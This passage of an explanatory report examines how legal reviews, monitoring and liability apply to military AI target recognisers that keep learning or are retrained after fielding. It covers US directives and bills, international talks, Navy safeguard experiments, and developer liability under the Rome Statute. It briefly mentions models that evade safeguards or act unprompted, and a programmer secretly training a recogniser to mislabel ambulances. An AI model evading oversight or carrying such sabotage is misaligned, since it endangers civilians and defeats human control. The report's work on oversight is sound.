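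CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 directive came out, asked the department to define how the senior review would treat retrained models. The directive does so only in part, because it lists algorithms among the relevant factors but doesn't define a substantial difference and has no separate rule for learning in use.

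The directive does require officials to compare a new version with the system they approved. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser ten times, and each time its error rate on civilian vehicles rises by 0.3 of a percentage point. No single step looks substantial, but together they raise the rate from 1 per cent to 4. Officials who compare the latest version with the approved system should notice the whole increase, but they could miss it if they compared each version only with the previous one.

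Three other provisions apply to changes that are too small for a new senior approval:

- The armed services must ensure that lawyers review any intended modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.
- After the first operational tests, testers must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features.
- The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

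The directive also assumes that models will need correcting. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to fix unintended behaviour.

The directive's requirements for the truck recogniser depend on where the army installs it. The directive doesn't apply to an unarmed reconnaissance drone. An attack drone whose operator selects each truck counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs legal review and testing but not senior approval. If the drone selects and attacks trucks by itself, it normally needs senior approval as well. The army could install the same retrained file on all three drones on the same day, and the developer might not know which rules applied.

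Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. In urgent cases, officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the services' separate duty to do legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

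### Whether the directive is still current

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the department did not appear to have published a new version. Unless it has issued one privately, the directive's January 2023 version remains in force.

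The memorandum tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which forces depend. This should prevent a developer from changing a model in service unnoticed, but an official who approves an update may consider only security and performance. The memorandum doesn't specify when approval should include a new legal review.

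Monitoring is a weak point in practice, and without it a service can't tell when changed conditions call for a new review. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

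Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts.

Meanwhile, the department has been shortening legal reviews for counter-drone weapons. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September requires lawyers to review these weapons within about ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment will avoid extensive review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

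The September memorandum also tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The quotation is from the department's release, as reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This rule is sensible when a second base installs an identical system. But officials could miss a new risk if they look for material changes only in the equipment, because a new season or civilian flight path can create a risk even when the system, configuration and use stay the same. Directive 3000.09 is safer here because it names the operating environment separately.

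### The Political Declaration

The United States also drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 32 states had endorsed by 1 November 2023. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) print the text with commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

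Paragraph B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep military AI within international law. A review is only an example, and a state could instead rely on training or on a system for reporting violations. Under Paragraph I, if a system learns by itself or keeps updating, states should use monitoring or some other process to check that its "critical safety features have not been degraded".

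The February 2023 draft in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* makes self-learning systems subject to monitoring, while the final text mentions monitoring as one possible process. Under the final text, states are freer to choose their methods but are still expected to keep the safety features intact as the system changes. Steene and Jenks add that systems learning in the field should have extra safeguards, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause.

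Paragraph I permits learning in use and doesn't require a second legal review. It also protects safety features, but these may not include everything the first reviewer relied on. For example, a recogniser could still have a working off switch but mislabel four times as many civilian vehicles as it did when it was reviewed.

The declaration has never been legally binding, so its effect in late 2026 depends on what the endorsing governments choose to do. Trump's June memorandum, which now sets American policy on AI in national security, doesn't mention it.

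### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts other autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated its call for a treaty after the UN conference of November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

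This test is about effects, so learning in use would not automatically make a weapon unlawful. A defensive system that adjusts to the radar echoes of incoming missiles over open sea might pass, while a target-recognition system that doesn't learn in use might fail over a crowded town. But a weapon that changes how it recognises targets during a mission would have great difficulty passing, because the commander who launches it can't know what it will have learned by the time it attacks. The ICRC's approach would apply to such a weapon even if its original review had been careful.

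The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus. In 2019 the states agreed on guiding principles that repeat the duty to review new weapons and extend human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle. The states did not specify which later changes call for another review.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument is still possible.

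The talks have produced no agreed rule for weapons that change after fielding, and none is likely before 2028. States party to Additional Protocol I still have to decide for themselves when a modified weapon has become a new one.

### Four changes to the truck recogniser

Suppose the recogniser is now part of an attack drone. The reviewer approved it for vehicles on main roads near the front, provided it mislabels no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. The army then considers four changes.

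| Change | What to test again | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Target recognition, recall and abort functions | Only if the patch alters one of them |
| New threshold | Errors on civilian and military vehicles, counted separately | If the setting is outside the range the reviewer approved |
| Retraining on a new region | The same errors, in both the old and the new region | Yes, if the drone will operate in the new region |
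| New target class | Recognition of the new class and of similar civilian objects | Yes |

The security patch closes a hole through which an enemy could take over the drone. Holding it back for a legal review would leave the drone exposed, and the patch raises no new question about whom the drone may attack. It still needs testing, and if it slows the radio link so much that an operator's abort command arrives too late, engineers should fix it. If the army decides to accept the delay, the lawyers will have to review the drone again, because they had assumed that the operator could stop an attack.

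The threshold is a harder case because the change is so small. At a threshold of 0.9, the recogniser finds 95 military vehicles a day and mislabels 5 of 500 civilian ones. If at 0.7 it finds 98 and mislabels 15, the error rate on civilian vehicles rises from 1 per cent to 3, which breaks the reviewer's condition even though the model itself is unchanged. The reviewer could prevent disputes by approving a range of settings in advance, say from 0.85 to 0.95, after seeing test results for both ends. Raising a threshold isn't always safer. A program that counts bystanders counts fewer people at a higher threshold, which lowers the estimate of civilian harm.

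Engineers normally retrain the model on images from a new region so that the drone can fly there. The reviewer's assumptions about expected use then no longer hold, because roads, vehicles and civilian habits may differ. The second review can be much shorter than the first and concentrate on civilian traffic, since the explosive and the airframe have not changed. The case for a legal review is weaker if engineers retrain the model to stop confusing farm lorries with army trucks on the roads already approved. Tests showing that the error rate has stayed below 2 per cent should then be enough.

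A new target class always needs a legal review. Suppose the army adds fuel tankers. An army truck is a military objective by its nature, but many tankers supply hospitals and farms, and a tanker's shape doesn't show where its fuel is going. Even identifying every tanker correctly would therefore not establish which ones are lawful targets. If the model already recognises tankers, an integrator could add them to the target list by editing one line, without retraining. For an autonomous drone, that edit would probably also require new senior approval under the American directive, because it changes the intended target set.

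A stricter approach would treat the system as a new weapon after every change to the model. Developers and programme offices in a hurry have good reason to describe a serious change as minor, and this approach would prevent that. But it would delay corrections that protect civilians, such as the one for farm lorries, and it would not cover the tanker edit, which does not change the model.

In his counter-drone memorandum, by contrast, Hegseth tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. This argument is strong for a system that shoots down drones attacking a base, because soldiers can die during a delay and the targets are machines. It is weaker for a weapon that attacks vehicles on roads civilians also use, because hasty approval shifts the risk from soldiers to civilian drivers.

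Whichever approach a state chooses, somebody has to recognise that a change matters, and the knowledge needed to do so is usually split between the developer and the reviewer. The developer knows what it altered in the model but may not know the conditions of a secret review, while the reviewer may see only a note that the new version "improves performance". The army could give the developer a short list of properties to report on with every version, such as the error rate on civilian vehicles and the classes the model can recognise, without disclosing the rest of the review. It would have to record the same properties for changes made by its own staff and integrators, since the developer won't know about those.

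## How can unlawful conduct be prevented while a system keeps changing?

Military AI software can get worse between legal reviews, and the first visible sign may be an attack on a civilian vehicle, such as a farm lorry. The safeguards in the table, listed in the order an army would use them, can stop some harmful changes and limit the damage from others. The army can run nearly all of them without the developer, but most depend on something the developer must supply before handover.

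| Safeguard | Who can run it without the developer | What the developer must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the system may learn | The unit, for areas and times; for other limits, a programmer with access to the software | Adjustable limits, or the source code |
| Freezing during missions | The unit | A switch that stops every kind of learning, including stored memory |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The operators who receive the warnings | The detector, or the training images to build one |
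| Test of the new version against the old | The military test body | Both versions, and labelled images unless the army has its own |
| Staged release | Headquarters | Permission to run two versions at once |
| Return to an earlier version | The unit or its technicians | A complete copy, including settings |
| Suspension of use | The commander | A way to switch off one function and keep the rest |
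| Records of each action | The armed force or its integrator | Logging and a version identifier |

### Limits on learning, and freezing

A limit on learning is most dependable when it is separate from the part that learns. Designers can let a drone adjust how it follows a vehicle through dust but lock the part that decides whether the vehicle is military. They can also add a fixed program that blocks any attack outside a permitted area, regardless of the model's output. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, the 2023 US Navy study, cites mathematical methods for guaranteeing that a learned controller stays within its specifications, and monitors that switch a system to a safe behaviour if it violates one.

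Such guarantees cover only what the fixed program can measure. It can check the time and, unless someone is jamming the satellite signal, the drone's position. It can't enforce a rule against attacking civilian vehicles, because that requires recognising them, which is the task the learning model may be getting wrong.

Freezing postpones all learning until the drone is back at base, though the drone can still save unusual images for engineers to use later. The unit can check that nothing changed with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file that changes if even one parameter does. The fingerprint also has to cover the settings and any stored memory.

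### Detecting unfamiliar images

A common tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It rebuilds an image well only if the image resembles those it was trained on, so a poor copy is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The detector doesn't need the correct label for the image, so it can be used during a mission.

The Navy researchers tested this idea as part of a larger design for automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Each of their image classifiers had two sets of parameters. The active set learned from new images, and the reserved set stayed the same until the active one qualified to replace it. To qualify, the active set had to meet safety and performance standards. The reserved set also had to be failing those standards or, if the users had chosen to maximise performance,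 merely be worse than the active set. A human supervisor then had to approve the replacement, unless a setting turned this requirement off.

A separate monitor used a stored test set to look for forgetting. It could warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

The researchers tested parts of the design on small greyscale images of digits, which they rotated and overlaid with random noise. They trained one classifier on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees. It identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. In separate trials, the autoencoders reconstructed digits less accurately the further the digits were rotated beyond the training range.

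However, a classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs. The digits at 10 to 20 degrees were outside the training range, but the classifier made no mistakes on them, so a strict detector would have given needless warnings. It is more dangerous for a detector to miss an input that the classifier gets wrong. A 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9, and an autoencoder would probably rebuild it well. Similarly, a covered farm lorry may look so much like the covered army trucks in the training images that the detector doesn't flag it.

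The researchers then tested whether retraining could keep up with change. They started with classifiers trained on digits rotated 0 to 20 degrees and rotated the incoming digits further at each step. When each step was 10 degrees, retraining made no significant difference. In a second series, which the researchers describe as slowly changing, retraining with fast replacement of old training data kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. The monitor also correctly flagged the systems that were not keeping up. But the steps in this series ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so the speed of change may not fully explain the difference between the two series. The researchers ran each series only three times.

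The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used small networks and simple pictures, and the researchers left the components that would predict and certify future performance to later work. The experiments show that a monitor and a retraining system can work together, but not how often they would detect that a weapon had started misidentifying civilian vehicles as military ones.

More recent public evidence also leaves open how reliably safeguards catch harmful changes. Singh and Loianno reported in 2026 that a memory built up in the field made their robotic system succeed more often, but a military tester can't infer from a higher success rate how many harmful changes a safeguard would miss. Ukraine's experience is evidence that an army can retrain its models frequently during a war, but it is weaker evidence that anyone catches the bad releases.

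### Testing and releasing a new version

Testing the old and new versions on the same labelled images is the easiest way to catch a bad update. If retraining raises a recogniser's error rate on civilian vehicles from 1 to 4 per cent, an army that keeps 2,000 images of civilian vehicles from several regions would find that the old version mislabels about 20 of them and the new one about 80. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap, and the test takes a few hours.

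The engineers who retrain the model shouldn't have the whole test set. If they tune each new version on the images the last one got wrong, the score will improve faster than the software does. The test body can withhold some images and add new ones as the traffic changes.

Stored tests can't include decoys that first appear next month. Before relying on the new version, the army can run it on the same video as the old one without showing operators the new version's labels. Suppose 500 civilian vehicles pass in a day, and the old version mislabels 5 of them and the new one mislabels 20. The two versions will then disagree about at least 15 vehicles. Analysts can examine the disagreements first, but this won't reveal vehicles that both versions get wrong. A cheap drone chip may not have room for both models, but the army can also compare them on recorded video at base.

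The army can then install the new version on a few drones. If 10 of its 200 drones carry it and a fault takes 20 days to find, the fault affects 200 drone-days of service instead of 4,000. The 10 drones need to fly where there are civilians, because if they all patrolled an abandoned front, the army would learn only how well the new version finds military trucks.

If the new version turns out worse, the army has to restore the old model together with its threshold, instructions and target database. The old model may never have been tested with the new threshold. The old version may also be unusable if the army has since changed the drones' cameras.

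Somebody has to order a suspension, and an officer who needs the drones tomorrow has a reason to wait for one more report. A written rule makes it harder to keep waiting. It could, for example, require suspending the recogniser after a set number of confirmed mistakes.

To apply such a rule, the army needs a record for every label that reaches an operator. It should contain the image, the label and score, the fingerprint of the model and its settings, and what the operator did next. A fingerprint is only a few dozen bytes, so even a strike drone with a poor radio link could send one before it explodes. An office outside the unit should automatically receive a copy, because otherwise the unit whose attack went wrong controls the evidence. The entry for what the vehicle actually was will often stay blank, though.

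### Why an alarm needs verified outcomes

Suppose the army manages to verify 100 of the civilian vehicles that the recogniser has labelled, and suspends it if at least 4 of the labels were wrong. If each vehicle has the same chance p of a wrong label, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of exactly k mistakes is

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles out of 100. Adding up the results for 0, 1, 2 and 3 mistakes and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance that the alarm sounds. At the original error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 2 per cent, so false alarms are rare. At 4 per cent it is only about 57 per cent. The army would miss a fourfold increase in errors more than two times in five.

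The army can lower the limit or check more vehicles:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% error rate | Chance of catching a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mistakes in 100 vehicles | 2% | 57% |
| 3 mistakes in 100 vehicles | 8% | 77% |
| 8 mistakes in 300 vehicles | 1% | 91% |

Lowering the limit to 3 makes false alarms more likely, and the risk adds up with each check. If the army completes 18 checks of 100 vehicles in a year and the recogniser works normally throughout, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly three in four. Commanders who have grounded drones because of a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

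Checking 300 vehicles is much better than checking 100, but if patrols can verify five a day, it takes 60 days instead of 20. At the higher error rate, the recogniser mislabels 20 civilian vehicles a day, or about 400 in 20 days and 1,200 in 60. The alarm can sound early if patrols find enough mistakes, but the army can't rely on that. The test on 2,000 stored images found the same fault in hours because people had already labelled the images.

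Five verified vehicles a day may be optimistic. The vehicles are often on enemy-held ground, where nobody can stop and search them. A vehicle that the drone doesn't attack drives away, and analysts rarely have time to find out where it went. An attack may destroy the evidence, since video of a burning lorry doesn't show whether it was carrying shells or grain. Relatives and local journalists may know what the lorry was carrying, but they may have no safe way to tell the army, and the army may suspect that the enemy is behind their reports.

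The vehicles the army verifies may also be a misleading sample. Patrols check roads their own side controls, where civilians may drive differently from those near the front. Investigators look mainly at attacks, which leaves out the wrong labels that operators rejected. An alarm based on either group could miss a rise in errors elsewhere, even if the army checked many vehicles.

The Navy researchers acknowledged that their monitor couldn't directly measure accuracy on live data, so they used trust scores as a substitute, such as a classifier's confidence and an image's similarity to its training images. These scores correlated with accuracy in their experiments, but retraining on images that are nearly all military can make a model give wrong answers with high confidence. The Air Force's experimental target recogniser was so overconfident that its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

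An army can create some verified cases itself by driving its own lorries, with and without tarpaulins, under its drones. It knows what each lorry is, so it could collect 100 results in a day or two. This test wouldn't reveal mistakes about vehicles the army doesn't have, but it would have exposed the confusion over covered lorries. The army could repeat it after every update without the developer's help.

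### Accurate labels and unlawful attacks

Suppose the recogniser improves until it never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. It correctly labels an army truck that has stopped outside a bakery where thirty people are queuing. Whether an attack would be proportionate depends partly on what the truck is doing. The military advantage may be large if the truck is taking ammunition to an assault due within the hour, but it is small if the truck is empty and broken down. The recogniser gives the truck the same label in both cases, and both labels count as correct when its error rate is calculated.

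Precautions also depend on facts the image doesn't show. If the truck is about to leave for an empty road, the commander may be required to wait. If a smaller weapon is available, it might spare the people in the queue. Making the recogniser better at identifying trucks can't settle these questions.

An army could lawfully use a recogniser with a 4 per cent error rate if people checked every label against other information and had time to reject it. One with a 0.1 per cent error rate could lead to unlawful attacks if crews stopped checking its labels because it was so rarely wrong. The duty to verify applies to each target, and the error rate is only an average over many vehicles. A commander with good reason to doubt one label can't dismiss that doubt just because the other 999 were right.

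The army therefore has to monitor its decisions as well as the software's labels. It can compare the number of bystanders it expected before each attack with the number investigators later find. If attacks expected to endanger two bystanders repeatedly endanger six, the estimates need correcting even if every target was an army truck. The army can also count how often operators reject a label. A fall from 10 rejections per 100 labels to 1 might mean that the software has improved or that operators have stopped checking them. A military lawyer would have to read individual cases to find out which.

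### Duties to monitor and report

Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk civilian systems apply, Article 72 will require the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 will require the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died.

These rules do not cover attack drones, because the Act excludes AI systems that companies supply or armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But international humanitarian law places no comparable duty on developers to collect data on how their software performs. The Act could cover recognition software used as a safety component in a city's traffic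 system but not the same software on an attack drone, where its mistakes can be far more serious.

The US Congress is considering reporting duties for military AI suppliers. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts totalling at least $100 million. It would apply only to those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a company that has.

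These suppliers would have to report their security measures and any suspected theft, sabotage or manipulation of their models. As Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, they would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour.

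The mislabelled farm lorries would probably not lead to a report under this bill. A small company that makes recognisers is unlikely to meet the spending thresholds. A large supplier might meet them but never hear about the lorries, because a duty to report what it discovers doesn't give it access to military records. If it did hear, it would have to decide whether a rise in errors from 1 to 4 per cent counted as a material vulnerability under a bill aimed mainly at espionage and tampering.

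The notification system in S. 5601 grew out of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The June bill deals much more directly with systems in use. Before the Pentagon could deploy an autonomous weapon or a tool that recommends targets for lethal operations, a senior official would have to ensure that safeguards were in place, including realistic testing, a record of known failure modes, fallback procedures, logging and continuous monitoring after deployment. An identified decision-maker would need the "authority and practical ability to pause" the system.

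The recogniser on an attack drone could need all of these safeguards. But the bill's list doesn't specify what the monitoring must measure, so an office could comply by tracking confidence scores. The duty to report incidents would bind only suppliers of frontier models. If the Pentagon itself discovered an incident, it would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days, but not the developer.

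Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, also from June, would require the Pentagon to document how it selected targets so that others could review an attack afterwards, and to update its reviews when AI capabilities change significantly. It would also protect staff who report AI misuse or safety concerns, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. This protection could matter to an operator who notices the farm lorries but whose commander doesn't want to hear about them.

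A House proposal comes closest to covering an ordinary fault like this one. The House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during operation. It would also require a policy on quickly revalidating AI systems that influence the use of force. A law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), noted that the draft protected certain disclosures but left other details vague. The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July included the incident programme, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of its sponsors.

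None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which doesn't appear to have acted on it. The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate hadn't taken up its own version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Negotiators were working on a compromise. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't enact by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

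According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the previous year's defence act already imposes a narrower duty. The Pentagon must tell congressional committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, including which weapon is involved, why, and for how long. These notices help Congress see when officials bypass the directive's safeguards, but not whether a weapon that went through those safeguards has since become worse.

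An army and a developer could write better reporting into their contract without waiting for Congress. The army could send a monthly count of verified mistakes for each version, sorted by type of vehicle, without saying where or when they occurred. The developer could promise to warn the army whenever another customer reported a fault in the same model. The enemy would learn little from a count of mislabelled covered lorries, but it might be enough for the engineers to recheck their training images.

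## Can a developer be guilty of a war crime committed after handover?

Suppose the fault in the truck recogniser causes an attack drone to label a covered farm lorry as military. The crew accept the label although they have time to check it, and the attack kills the driver. The crew have failed to take precautions, but that alone is not a war crime. To convict anyone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act, a causal connection between that person's conduct and the attack, the required state of mind, and a link to an armed conflict. All four are hard to prove against an engineer who finished work on the software months earlier.

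### The terms of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC tries people, not companies, and leaves a case to national courts if they are genuinely willing and able to deal with it. Some national courts apply different definitions of the same crimes.

| Provision | Who can be guilty | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(3)(a) | Someone who commits the crime alone, jointly or "through another person" | The other person need not be guilty |
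| Article 25(3)(c) | Someone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists", including by providing the means | The helper acts "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime |
| Article 25(3)(d) | Someone who contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose | The contribution is intentional, and the person either aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that it intends the crime |
| Article 28(a) | A military commander, or someone effectively acting as one, whose forces commit crimes | The commander had effective control, knew or should have known, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures |
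| Article 28(b) | A civilian superior whose subordinates commit crimes | As above, but the superior knew or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Article 30 also requires the accused to have acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

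### Whose attack it is

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if nobody is hurt. Additional Protocol I also requires the attack to cause death or serious injury. Under both treaties, the crime requires that somebody carry out an attack. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) argues that this is always the weapon's user, even when software selects the target. If a conventional weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, the soldier who fired it has still made the attack, and the difficult question is whether the soldier is to blame. Gaeta sees no reason to treat software differently.

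On this view, the engineer has not carried out the attack. The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack put more weight on the developer's contribution. In a passage quoted by the website Rethinking SLIC, they write that a highly autonomous weapon could "partly or fully displace combat personnel" from their traditional roles. Winter (2021) reports in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* that they argue that the more autonomous the weapon, the more control passes from the operator to the developers of its software.

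A drone's crew carry out the attack, but the developer may have decided long before which vehicles the drone will treat as targets. That decision might make the developer a criminal too, though McFarland and McCormack expect a prosecutor to face significant obstacles under existing statutes and case law.

A developer could be guilty of committing the crime through another person. If a programmer secretly trained the recogniser to label ambulances as military vehicles, the crew would be innocent and the programmer would be using them to attack the wounded. Winter accepts that the law covers such a case but expects it to be rare, because programmers have little to gain and their colleagues would notice. Colleagues are less likely to notice sabotage in a trained model than in ordinary code, where they can read the suspicious line, because they can't find a few hundred wrongly labelled images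 by reading the model's parameters.

An engineer who works close to the operation may also come nearer to carrying out the attack. Gaeta observes that "directing" an attack seems to cover every step of the decision to attack, while "launching" one may cover only the violence itself. If a company engineer adds covered lorries to the drone's target list on the morning of a strike, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer helped to direct the strike, though Gaeta doesn't take the argument that far.

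### When the developer's work is a cause

Marta Bo argues in detail that programmers can cause war crimes. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) starts from the usual test, under which an accused person's act is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test includes too many people. If a drone kills a lorry driver, for example, the people who made the drone's engine also count as having caused the death.

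Bo therefore holds a programmer responsible only if the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk and preventing it was part of the programmer's job. An engineer who designs the part of the recogniser that separates civilian from military vehicles is responsible for its foreseeable mistakes. If an outside firm mislabelled the training images and the engineer had no way of knowing, Bo would not hold the engineer responsible. She also excludes failures caused by enemy tactics that the programmer could not have foreseen, including many cases of drift.

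According to Bo, programmers' control begins when they write the software and continues while the weapon is in use, because their decisions shape how it behaves. This differs from being able to see, change or stop the system after handover. Control in Bo's sense can establish that a developer helped to cause a strike, but not that the developer could have prevented it at the time.

Her limits also depend on her assumption that programmers don't yet understand data and learning methods well enough to owe a duty of care over them. That assumption is getting harder to defend, because companies have spent years retraining recognisers on footage from Ukraine, and the US Department of Defense recommends that developers document where their training data came from. An engineer in 2026 can't easily claim to be surprised when a model trained on few images of farm lorries misidentifies them.

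### Whether learning in use breaks the connection

Gaeta traces the opposing argument to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. A machine that learns from its surroundings has to make mistakes while it operates, and Matthias argued that nobody can trace those mistakes back to its developer or user. Suppose a developer delivers a recognition model that mislabels 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. The model keeps learning while deployed on a front that civilians have left, and after three weeks it mislabels 4 per cent. If it then mislabels a farm lorry because of what it learned there, the parameters that caused the error were not in the delivered model, and no engineer chose them.

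But an engineer chose to let the model change itself and chose what it would learn from. Under one theory that Bo discusses, causation depends on whether an intervening event happened by chance or can be attributed to the accused person's own act. A learning system that changes in response to its surroundings is doing what its developer built it to do. The causal link is more likely to break if the enemy corrupts the learning with a trick that no competent engineer would have expected.

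Whether the developer could foresee the error depends on how precisely the error is described. Nobody could have predicted that the drone would mislabel this lorry on this road in September. But if an engineer wrote in a memo before delivery that the model would start labelling civilian vehicles as military after a few weeks without civilian traffic, that engineer foresaw the kind of error, though not the specific instance. The engineer is in the same position as a person who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night, whom no court would acquit for not knowing which car would be underneath.

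For causation, it should be enough that the kind of error was foreseeable. The software's learning after handover excuses the developer only from kinds of error that a competent engineer could not have predicted. It also makes causation harder to prove, because without a saved copy of the model from the time of the mistake, a prosecutor may be unable to show that this learning caused it rather than, for example, a threshold the crew had lowered.

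### What the developer must have known or intended

Even if the memo proves causation, it may not prove the state of mind that Article 30 requires. The engineer knew that some labels would be wrong, but probably hoped that crews would reject them. Dolus eventualis means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it, and the related common-law idea of recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The ICC excluded both from Article 30 in its judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

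In "Scapegoats!", a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Afonso Seixas Nunes wants courts to accept dolus eventualis, which would make programmers liable if they foresaw that a weapon might break the law and took the risk. He also insists that nobody should be punished who was in no position to know. He thinks people make scapegoats of commanders, by blaming them for errors no commander could have foreseen, or of the machine, which lets everyone else escape blame.

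Seixas Nunes relies on an early decision in the ICC case against Thomas Lubanga, in which the judges were open to dolus eventualis. The later Katanga judgment rejected it, so his argument is better read as a proposal to change the law than as a description of it. Bo considers the question still open. She concedes that without these lower standards, programmers would escape responsibility in most realistic cases.

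A prosecutor might try to meet the stricter standard with statistics. If each wrong label has a chance q of leading to an attack, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one attack after N wrong labels is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

A recogniser that mislabels 20 civilian vehicles a day produces 2,000 wrong labels in 100 days. If each wrong label has a one in 500 chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack on a civilian vehicle is about 98 per cent. An engineer who knew these figures could be nearly certain that somebody would die, while thinking it very unlikely that any particular vehicle would be hit.

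This probably wouldn't satisfy the ICC. A car manufacturer also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and courts don't treat that knowledge as intent to kill. As Gaeta reads the ICC's rules, this crime also requires the accused to have intended both the attack and that civilians should be its object. An engineer who expects crews to hit farm lorries by mistake doesn't necessarily intend anyone to attack civilians. The statistics would be more damaging if the engineer knew that crews never checked the labels, because a "military" label would then nearly always lead to an attack.

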